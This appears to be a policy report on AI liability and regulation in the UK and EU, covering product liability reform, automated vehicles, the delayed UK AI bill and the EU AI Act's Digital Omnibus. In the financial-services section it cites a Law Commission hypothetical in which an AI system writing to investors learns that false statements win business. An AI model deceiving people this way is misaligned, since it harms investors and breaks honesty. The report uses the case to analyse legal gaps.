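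The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover diagnostic software even if it comes without equipment. Manufacturers have to show that a device meets safety requirements before they sell it, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can take unsafe devices off the market. This protects future patients more than those already injured. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has made recommendations for future rules, and Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, has responded to them.

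Financial firms that use AI must still follow the Financial Conduct Authority's ordinary rules on customers and senior managers. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), policymakers are increasingly concerned with how these rules will work as AI systems move from helping staff to taking decisions themselves.

In the Law Commission's example from finance, a company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns that false statements bring in more business. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, the company commits an offence only if it made the statements knowingly or recklessly. No employee knew about them, and recklessness, as in the draft criminal code, requires awareness of the risk. The company might therefore have committed no crime if its tests had shown no problem.

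### Conflicts, overlaps and open questions

Few of these rules conflict in the strict sense that obeying one means breaking another. A hospital needs data on patients' ethnicity to check a program for racial bias. Data protection law restricts the use of such data, but the Data Protection Act 2018 makes an exception for equality monitoring. A patient may need evidence that contains a company's trade secrets, but a court can order the company to disclose documents on confidential terms.

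Overlaps are much more common. The device rules, the 1987 Act and the law of negligence all require someone to judge whether the program was safe enough, but they apply different standards at different times. A patient can still sue over a program the regulator has approved. The overlap costs companies money, but they can still comply with all three.

Some of the rules are inconsistent but don't conflict. For example, the program is a device under the 2002 regulations but probably not a product under the 1987 Act. The law will also soon differ within the UK. CMS's *Product Liability reform* notes that Northern Ireland has to adopt the European Union's new product liability rules by 9 December 2026. Those rules cover software, so for products that reach the market after that date, a patient in Belfast may have a claim that a patient in Liverpool lacks.

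The unsettled points would probably decide the scan case. They include which companies behind a program owe the patient a duty, how far a doctor may rely on the result, and what makes the program defective. A comprehensive AI statute could leave the overlaps alone, but it would have to answer these questions or leave them to the courts. New duties to test programs and keep records might help patients get evidence, but would not give them a claim for defective software supplied on its own unless the statute also amended the 1987 Act.

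### The product liability review

The Law Commission published its first report on liability for defective products in the 1970s. Parliament legislated in 1987, when it had to implement a 1985 European directive. This time a government department is sponsoring the Commission's work, as the Commission now normally requires. The Commission's December 2025 terms of reference, *Product Liability*, describe the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission will consider whether software should count as a product when a customer downloads it, whether claimants have too much to prove, and how the ten-year limit should work for products that change after sale.

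The Commission opened a public consultation on 8 October 2026. Its provisional proposals, on the project page, the Law Commission's *Product liability*, would change the scan case in several ways:

- Software and AI systems would be products whether they came inside a machine, on a disk or over the internet.
- Courts could presume a defect in cases of exceptional difficulty over evidence, and the producer could try to disprove it.
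- Online marketplaces and some other businesses in the supply chain could be liable.
- The ten-year limit would start again if the producer substantially modified the product, and would be 25 years for harm that takes a long time to appear.

The first proposal would treat the scanner and the subscription alike. The second would help a patient who cannot find out why the program failed, but only in exceptional cases. The Commission would also keep the existing defences, in an updated form. Businesses have until 14 January 2027 to object. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and any change would then need an Act of Parliament. Freshfields took the terms of reference to mean that the Commission had already decided on reform and was asking only how.

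### One statute or several repairs?

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has made the case for general legislation. In September 2026 its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the legal landscape "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The committee also objected that large developers could pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. Its twenty recommendations include duties of due diligence on developers and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

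The committee heard about software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without good reason. These cases differ from the misread scan because people often do not know that AI was involved, so a right to sue is of limited use to them. Foundation models are another problem, because one model may be part of a scan program, a recruitment tool and a chatbot. The medical regulator deals with the first and other regulators with the rest, but none supervises the model itself. Reform by area would have to deal with the same developer several times.

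The Taskforce was more reassuring. It found "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not apply to AI, and saw no need for a special liability regime because judges had adapted the common law to earlier technologies. It did warn of liability gaps where claimants cannot prove what caused an autonomous system's decision. The Taskforce has considerable authority on private law, but the Law Gazette describes it as a body set up to promote UK jurisdictions for technology business, which gives it some reason to find English law adequate.

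These views are more compatible than they seem, because the Taskforce asked whether an injured person could sue someone under existing private law, while the committee asked whether the law as a whole protects people's rights, including before any harm occurs. The Law Commission did not choose between them. It asked whether the duties of people who use AI should develop through court decisions, regulators' guidance or comprehensive legislation, and left the question open.

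The government is also considering changes to the law in particular areas. In the October 2026 Budget it promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the product liability review. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, notes that the promise was one bullet point in a 166-page document and that no one had yet said which department would be in charge.

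The Law Commission also discusses a more radical option, making some AI systems legal persons, as companies are. An injured person could then sue the system itself, which might close liability gaps. But developers might also use the system as a shield against claims, and someone would have to fund it so that it could pay damages. The Commission doubts that any current system is advanced enough. In the scan case, insurance would be a simpler way to compensate the patient than a lawsuit against a program, and Parliament has already taken that approach for cars.

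### Self-driving vehicles

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 provides that if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim. The victim does not have to prove that the vehicle was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

That dealt with compensation but did not settle who would be responsible for how the vehicle drove. In 2018 the government asked the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart to review the law, and they reported in January 2022. Parliament adopted most of their scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A vehicle needs authorisation before it can legally drive itself, and it must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The person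 in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

This is the best British evidence for fixing the law one area at a time. Someone is responsible for each foreseeable problem, whereas the patient with the misread scan can't count on that. But cars were a favourable subject because insurance was already compulsory, vehicles already needed approval, and a government department wanted the reform. A similar rule for hospitals could have the NHS pay the patient first and then claim from the software company, but taxpayers would bear the initial cost, which ministers might not welcome.

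The vehicle scheme also depends on general law. During their review, the Commissions asked whether product liability law needed to change for defective software in vehicles. Bevan (2019) answered yes in a draft reply, *Law Commission Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, and inferred that the question mainly concerned insurers trying to recover their money. Such an insurer may have to argue about whether software sent to a car after its sale is a product. The Law Commission left that question to a review of product liability as a whole, which began more than three years after the vehicles report.

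Progress has been slow even though the responsible department supports the reform. Much of the 2024 Act depends on regulations that ministers have to write. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it aimed to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027 and would allow small commercial pilots of self-driving taxis and buses from spring 2026. If it meets the 2027 target, reforming the law for this one use of AI will have taken nine years from the start of the Commissions' review.

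## Why has Britain's promised AI bill not appeared?

In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Labour won, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to keep the promise. Ministers first planned a short bill, then put it aside for a larger one, and most recently argued that Britain cannot usefully legislate alone.

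### Leaving AI to existing regulators

The previous Conservative government had chosen not to legislate. Its March 2023 White Paper asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields. The Commons science committee's report *Governance of AI* lists them as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress (the chance to challenge a decision and have it put right). The medical regulator would judge whether a program that reads scans was safe, for example, while the financial regulator would judge whether a lending program was fair. Neither received new powers. The government expected to give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles "when parliamentary time allows", but never did.

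The committee published its report in May 2024, shortly before the election. According to Wired-GOV's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, it thought regulation by sector was the right approach but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if gaps appeared.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, had already introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It was a private member's bill, meaning it did not come from the government. The bill would have created an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between their powers. Businesses that developed or used AI would have had to appoint an AI officer, and anyone training a model would have had to give the Authority a record of the data and copyright works they used.

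The bill was only a few pages long because it left most of the detail to regulations that ministers would write later. It also left the Authority to work out how AI fitted with existing law. Parliament can therefore pass a statute without solving that problem, but someone still has to solve it afterwards.

The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but Parliament closed for the election before the Commons could consider it. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* tracker lists evidence published in April 2026 in which campaigners were still citing it. It had not become law when the parliamentary session ended that spring, so, as a private member's bill, it lapsed. Holmes's bill was much smaller than the criminal code, but Lord Hailsham's warning about what an individual peer could achieve applied to it too.

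### The short bill and the wait for Washington

The King reads out the government's plans for legislation at the opening of each session of Parliament. In July 2024 he said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. The wording was cautious, and the government named no AI bill among those it planned to introduce.

Ministers had in mind a short bill that would have required companies to let the AI Security Institute test their most advanced models. The institute, a government body founded in 2023, already tested such models with the companies' agreement, so the bill would mainly have turned a voluntary arrangement into a legal duty. In evidence on the UK Parliament website, one witness to the human rights committee's inquiry quoted the government as saying that the bill was for "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected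 it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

The first reported reason for delay was the change of president in the United States. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (March 2025) links the delay to a summit in Paris the month before. At the summit, the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation, and Britain, unlike several other countries, declined to sign the declaration. At this stage the explanation rested on press reports about what ministers were thinking.

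### Copyright and the "comprehensive" bill

The second reason was copyright. Developers copy huge amounts of text, pictures and music to train their models. Copying a protected work in Britain normally requires the owner's permission, and the exception for computer analysis covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed to extend the exception to commercial developers unless the owner had opted out. Musicians, authors, newspapers and film-makers objected that they would have to police the use of their work, often without any way to find out who had copied it.

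Copyright holders' supporters in Parliament had no AI bill to amend, so they used the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about sharing data and proving identity online. Peers led by the film director Beeban Kidron voted repeatedly to make AI developers disclose the copyright works they had used, and the government used its Commons majority to remove the requirement each time. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes this exchange between the Houses, known as ping-pong, as contentious. The bill became law on 19 June 2025 with very little in it about AI and copyright. It gave the government nine months to publish an economic assessment and a report on options such as licensing, transparency and enforcement, including for AI developed abroad.

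On 7 June, while the Houses were still arguing, The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (2025) reported that the government now expected to cover safety and copyright in one law. The bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which meant a delay of about a year.

The plan appealed to ministers because they could tell the creative industries that a suitable bill was on its way. But it also tied the safety rules, which had caused little argument in Parliament, to a dispute that the government had just failed to settle. A bill on safety and copyright would also have been less comprehensive than the European Union's law. It would not have set rules for AI in every sector, or established whom the patient with the misread scan could sue.

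The reports on copyright were due in March 2026. That month, newspapers reported a further delay to the AI bill, and the King's Speech of 13 May did not include it. The timing suggests that copyright was still delaying the bill, although ministers were also losing interest in its original purpose.

### A change of purpose and a change of Prime Minister

Kanishka Narayan, who became minister for AI in September 2025, explained his approach to the MPs and peers of the Joint Committee on Human Rights the following February (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He had just returned from a summit in Delhi and was pleased that governments there had talked more about harms people were already suffering, such as online abuse, than about distant risks to humanity. He preferred rules aimed at particular harms, whereas the promised bill was about the most powerful models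 and the risks they might create. He also doubted that static regulation would suit a technology that changed so quickly. His doubt resembles the old objection that a criminal code would freeze the law.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026 and gave AI more prominence. Narayan kept responsibility for AI, was promoted and began to attend Cabinet. There were signs that the new government might worry less about Washington. At the Business and Trade Committee's hearing on 8 July, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the chairman, Liam Byrne, cited a *Financial Times* report that Burnham's team was concerned about a growth model centred on the United States.

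In its September report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the government for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Ministers missed the two-month deadline for replying. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said only that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

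Burnham gave a fuller answer on 30 November to the Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other committees. He read out part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) records that he then set out four principles: humans should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should be a force for good. He wanted other countries to agree to these in a "Manchester Compact" during 2027, when Britain would chair the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, but does not mention an AI bill.

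Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that international agreement would come before any dedicated law at home. On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British law might cost the country its access to the most advanced models. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, which had been the core of the short bill.

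Press reports had already pointed to foreign pressure, and now a minister had given it as an explanation too. The fear has some basis. Constantin cites a *Guardian* report that officials thought the AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Byrne had also said at the July hearing that the United States had recently delayed British access to some advanced models. But Britain had no AI law at the time, so not legislating does not guarantee access. It is also unclear that the companies would leave. According to Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham told the Liaison Committee that people at the leading laboratories had said intervention was needed, though they were talking about global rules.

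### Smaller laws in the meantime

The government has used other bills to deal with particular problems. Narayan told the human rights committee that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, because that Act covers services that let users talk to one another or search the internet. A person who confides in a chatbot may be doing neither. Ministers therefore used the Crime and Policing Bill to ask Parliament for power to bring such chatbots within the Act.

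The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill matters more to the companies that build the models. It was originally meant to protect services such as energy, water and health from attack. Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*) told the Commons on 12 October that the government could not rely only on developers to assess the risks of their own systems, and that he would look at what the bill could do. Later that month the government proposed a new clause. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

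If Parliament passes the clause, ministers will gain part of what the short bill was meant to provide, without a separate AI bill. The clause is in some tension with Reynolds's warning six weeks later, but the two are compatible if the government wants a power to test in some cases and no general duty to submit every model. That distinction might not much reassure a company that feared British regulation.

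Piecemeal laws would still leave much missing. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, counted ten gaps in the rules for the most advanced AI in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. For example, developers have no general duty to report serious incidents, and ministers have no power to stop a release. Piecemeal laws also weaken the case for a general law, because each removes an urgent problem that might have persuaded a government to find time for one.

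### Was existing law the difficulty?

Ministers and journalists have given several reasons for the delays, but none of them is the difficulty of fitting the bill into existing law. The short bill is the best evidence that this was not the original problem. It should have been easy to fit in, because it would have added one duty for a few companies and left product liability, data protection and medical device law unchanged, but ministers dropped it before any other version.

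Copyright is a partial exception, since the government tried and failed to change existing law. Both sides could understand the proposed copyright exception with an opt-out, but the trouble was that it would have moved a valuable right from one industry to another. J. C. Smith's difficulty with the law on impossible crimes was different, because nobody had an interest in keeping the conflicting rules.

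The closest thing to an official acknowledgement concerns a treaty. In September 2024 Britain signed a convention on AI and human rights drawn up by the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. At the February hearing Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked why Britain had not ratified it. Narayan saw no significant obstacle but described the work as extensive. The government was still deciding how to adapt its commitments to a "primarily sector-led" system of regulation, and had not settled whether they would cover all private companies. A general AI statute would raise the same question, but Narayan was explaining the delay to the treaty and did not connect it with the bill.

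Others thought the government had not prepared enough. At the same hearing Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, pointed out that its predecessor had already asked for an analysis of gaps in regulation in 2023. Byrne's committee wanted a strategy to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. The regulators seemed more worried about money. Computer Weekly reported in February 2026 that at least thirteen of them had some responsibility for AI, and that the head of the Equality and Human Rights Commission called resources the greatest hurdle.

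The law may still have been hard to reconcile. The criminal code's problems are well documented because Smith's team published its draft and defended it. The government has published no draft of an AI bill, so any similar problems may be recorded only in unpublished papers, or the drafters may not have reached them.

### The AI bill beside the criminal code

Both projects needed time in the same Parliament, and no government introduced a bill for either. In other respects they have less in common.

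| | Criminal code | AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Complete draft in 1989 | None |
| Government promise | A core code, in 2001 | Rules for developers of the most powerful models, in 2024 |
| Change of plan | Divided into smaller bills | Widened to include copyright |
| Organised opposition | No industry opposed it | Creative industries, over copyright |
| Foreign pressure | None | Fear of losing access to American models |

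Shortage of parliamentary time explains little in either case. Since 2024 the government has found time for bills on data, crime and cyber security, all of which touch on AI. But in both cases MPs and peers tend to attach their causes to whatever bill is passing. They have done this with criminal justice bills, and the copyright campaign did it with the data bill. Campaigners would probably have tried to add copyright to the short AI bill too, whether or not ministers wanted it there.

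When its criminal code bill ran into trouble, the Law Commission divided it. Ministers responded to trouble with their AI bill by making it larger, which gave more people a reason to fight over it. They have since passed or proposed smaller measures in other bills.

Frequent changes of minister also explain less here than they did for the Law Commission's criminal code. By December 2026 Narayan had been responsible for AI for fifteen months, under two Prime Ministers, and had still not brought forward a general bill.

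Low priority is the best explanation for the code's failure, but it fits the AI bill less well, because Burnham has made AI a leading theme of his government and chairs its committee on the subject. His ministers have chosen to pursue an international agreement and narrower powers because they think a general law might do harm. Whether or not they are right, they have to consider whether another country would withhold something from Britain in response to such a law, which no Home Secretary had to consider when deciding whether to redefine recklessness.

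## How did the European Union pass a comprehensive AI statute, and what happened when it met existing law?

In 2024 the European Union passed the AI Act, the kind of general AI law that Britain has put off. The Act adds to older law instead of replacing it, so it could be expected to be easier to pass than a criminal code but harder to apply. That is roughly what happened, although missing technical standards caused more of the difficulty in applying it than clashes with older law did.

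### From promise to statute

Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation within her first hundred days as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. She took office in December 2019, and the Commission published its proposal in April 2021. The Act had a persistent sponsor in the Commission, which alone can normally propose EU laws. Its proposals do not lapse at the end of a parliamentary session, whereas Lord Holmes's bill in Britain did.

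The Commission wanted to protect the single market. If each of the 27 member states wrote its own rules, a company might have to adapt its product for each country. John Thompson had a similar motive for the Canadian criminal code.

The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, had to agree on the text. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), they added a chapter on general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which had appeared after the Commission wrote its proposal. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models in late 2023, and the final talks ran for days, partly over police use of facial recognition. Some companies also objected. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but withdrew the remark within days. Parliament approved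 the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### How the Act fits beside older law

The Act's rules depend on how risky a system is. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Developers may sell high-risk systems if they meet duties such as managing risks, checking the quality of training data, keeping records and making human oversight possible. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the only duty is to make clear that people are dealing with a machine. Most AI falls into none of these groups, and the Act imposes almost nothing on it.

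A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in recruitment, exams, credit decisions or border control. These are known as stand-alone systems. A system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to, and here the drafters relied on existing EU product-safety laws, which are listed in Annex I to the Act. If one of these laws requires an outside body to assess a product, AI counts as high-risk when it is that product or a safety component of it.

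The annex has two sections with very different effects:

- Section A originally listed twelve laws, on products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI in these products, alongside the product law.
- Section B originally listed eight laws, mostly on vehicles, aircraft, ships and railways. Most of the Act does not apply to AI in these products. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

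Section A applies a second law to products, while Section B keeps them under one law whose contents change over time. The drafters therefore did not need a single answer for every industry. They also tried to prevent double work under Section A by including the AI duties in the assessment that the product law already requires and letting manufacturers keep one set of documents.

The Act leaves data protection, consumer protection and product liability law in force. In one exception, it allows developers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions to check a system for bias. It gives no general right to compensation. If the hospital with the misread scan were in Lyon, the Act would regulate the company that made the program, but the patient would have to claim damages under other laws.

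### Two attempts to reform liability

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives to adapt those other laws to AI. A directive requires each member state to change its own law by a set date, while a regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people bring claims based on fault. If a recruitment program rejects a qualified applicant because its developer trained it on faulty records, the applicant in most countries has to show that someone was careless and that the carelessness led to the rejection, although the companies hold nearly all the evidence. Under the directive, a court could have ordered the developer or the employer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the applicant then proved a relevant breach of duty that was reasonably likely to have affected the program's output, the court would have presumed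 that it did. The company could have tried to disprove this, and the applicant would still have had to show that the output caused the loss.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. In its work programme, it said only that it foresaw no agreement and would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. That same week, JD Vance criticised European regulation at the Paris summit. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that American pressure was the reason for the withdrawal and said the aim was to make Europe more competitive. Opponents of the directive had also argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules made it unnecessary.

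This proposal reached furthest into existing national law. Each country has its own rules on fault, developed over generations by its legislature and courts, and the directive would have changed how judges in 27 countries dealt with evidence. Existing law may have been the obstacle, but the Commission did not identify the points on which governments disagreed, and the other directive passed even though it replaced an existing law outright.

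### The revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 replaces the 1985 directive behind Britain's 1987 Act. Software and AI systems now count as products however the customer receives them, so the patient in Lyon would have the same claim whether the program came inside the scanner or by subscription. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national progress, describes the other main changes. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both. People can also claim for lost data and for medically recognised psychological injury.

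A company's responsibility no longer ends when it sells the product. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian guide for small firms, explains that a company can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, for as long as it controls the software. It also notes that the €500 threshold for property damage is disappearing.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after 8 December. In late summer Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that the new rules would cover apps, other software and AI from 9 December. In Austria, Januschewsky wrote five days before the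 deadline that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. People injured there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company until Austrian law reflects it.

National laws will also differ where the directive permits it. Finland, unlike most member states, will still deny producers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have proposed easier tests for when a court may presume a defect, though Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this.

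The directive does not cover purely financial loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money. The directive does not cover the rejected job applicant's loss either. Someone harmed while a developer is still testing a system may also have no claim, because the directive applies only to products that have been put on the market or into service.

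These gaps have revived interest in the withdrawn proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed debate to recent incidents involving AI agents, some of which happened during testing. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist in the European Parliament, argued there for a new European approach. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the parties that usually support von der Leyen do not agree on one, and quotes a Green member's comparison: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

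### The missing standards

The AI Act states its high-risk duties in general terms. A system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but the Act gives no figure for a scan program or a recruitment tool. The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical documents written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the duties it covers. This made the Act easier to pass, because legislators did not have to agree on how accurate each kind of system should be.

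In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked the standards bodies to deliver these documents by April 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the bodies missed this deadline and a second one in August 2025. By late October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared, while work on the others continued. Many member states were also late in choosing the authorities to enforce the Act.

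The high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems and a year later to AI in products. Without the standards, a company would have had to decide for itself what "appropriate" meant and risk a fine if a regulator disagreed.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, an omnibus being a law that changes several others at once. The high-risk duties would start once the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, or on a final date if they never were. Parliament and the Council replaced this conditional start with fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

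The relation between the Act and older product laws was harder to settle. Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A to Section B, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The final text moved only machinery. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators missed an expected agreement in late April because they still disagreed about Annex I. They reached one in early May. *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German workplace safety body, describes the machinery change as presented at short notice and long contentious.

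Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The Council approved it on 29 June. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the first of the old dates.

The Commission's proposal and the final law differ on several points:

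| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | When standards or other support are ready, with final dates in 2027 and 2028 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Stays in Section A | Moves to Section B |
| Systems in listed high-risk uses that the developer considers low-risk | No public registration | Registration with fewer details |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it, but to no fixed level |
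| Sensitive data for bias checks | Allowed where necessary | Allowed only where strictly necessary |
| AI-made sexual images of real people without consent | No new rule | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

### A factory press and a scan program

A factory press might use a camera and an AI system to stop the press if a worker's hand comes too close. Because the AI system has a safety function, it is high-risk under the AI Act if it is also one of the machine-learning systems that an outside body must assess under the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines.

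Without the Omnibus, the manufacturer would have had to satisfy both laws. Machinery law covers matters such as guards, emergency stops and control failures. From August 2027 the AI Act would also have required the manufacturer to check that the training images were good enough, record the system's operation, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. One assessment would have covered both laws, but the engineers would still have had to read both and, eventually, two sets of standards.

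Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply to the press directly, including the one that classifies the system as high-risk. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards for machinery exist, the manufacturer can show compliance by following those written for the AI Act. If neither set is ready, companies still have to assess the risks, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to work from current technical standards and the state of scientific knowledge.

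The manufacturer may therefore do much the same work under one law instead of two. The factory that buys the press may have less to do, because the AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at work, but the Omnibus does not require the Commission to transfer this duty to machinery law. Other workplace safety laws may require something similar.

The scan program from the hospital example is a medical device, and the Omnibus left medical devices in Section A. Its developer will have to comply with device law and the AI Act together:

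| | Press before the Omnibus | Press now | Scan program now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section of Annex I | A | B | A |
| Source of the AI duties | The AI Act, directly | The Machinery Regulation, once the Commission amends it | The AI Act, directly |
| AI duties apply from | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Possible relief from overlap | One assessment for both laws | One law | One assessment, and perhaps fewer AI Act duties |

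The law's stated reasons for moving machinery are the "specific nature" of the sector and the need for simpler rules. These reasons do not show why a press should fall under one law and a medical scan program under two, since makers of medical devices could also call their sector unusual. The Commission had proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to Section B as part of a separate revision of device law.

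The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only adjusted the press's speed to save electricity would not count as one unless its failure could endanger health and safety.

### The power to limit the Act

For products that remain in Section A, the Omnibus lets the Commission remove overlaps one at a time. The Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it can limit, and for which systems. It can limit a duty only where the product law gives equal or better protection, and the overall level of protection must not fall. For the scan program, the duty to manage risks is an obvious candidate because device law already contains a similar one. The duty to examine training data for bias is a weaker candidate because device law has no equally specific rule.

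The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, requires the Commission to use delegated acts. The Council of the EU's press release of 29 June, *Artificial Intelligence*, instead refers to "implementing acts", as does AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page of answers from the Slovenian regulator. The phrase may have survived from an earlier version, since Taylor Wessing also mentioned implementing acts in May, when it was working partly from a leaked draft.

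The difference affects who can stop the Commission. A committee of national representatives supervises most implementing acts, and Parliament has no veto. Under the Omnibus, Parliament or the Council has three months to reject a delegated act, and can extend this by another three. Either can also revoke the power. Parliament could therefore block a Commission decision that device law already dealt adequately with human oversight.

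### Standards, duplication and cost

Supporters of the Omnibus gave several reasons for it. The official text puts most weight on delay, attributing a burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and late national arrangements. It discusses duplication mainly in the parts about machinery and the power to limit duties, where it is not entirely consistent. It says that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", but also that the Act and machinery law "might lead to overlaps".

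Businesses were more definite about duplication. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes a joint statement of 12 March in which several business organisations warned of overlapping and possibly conflicting obligations. They wanted the AI rules for products already covered by product laws to appear only in those laws.

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. In Niestadt's breakdown, €222.75 million comes from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI, between €68 million and €204 million from delaying the high-risk duties, and €2.5 million from extending some concessions to medium-sized firms. These items make up almost the whole estimate, so it gives very little information about the cost of overlapping laws. The final law restored a weaker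 form of the duty to make sure staff understood AI, which probably reduced the largest saving.

The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. In its original assessment of the AI Act, it had estimated the maximum cost to a company at €10,000, but it now accepted that several costs could be higher.

### Did the changes weaken protection?

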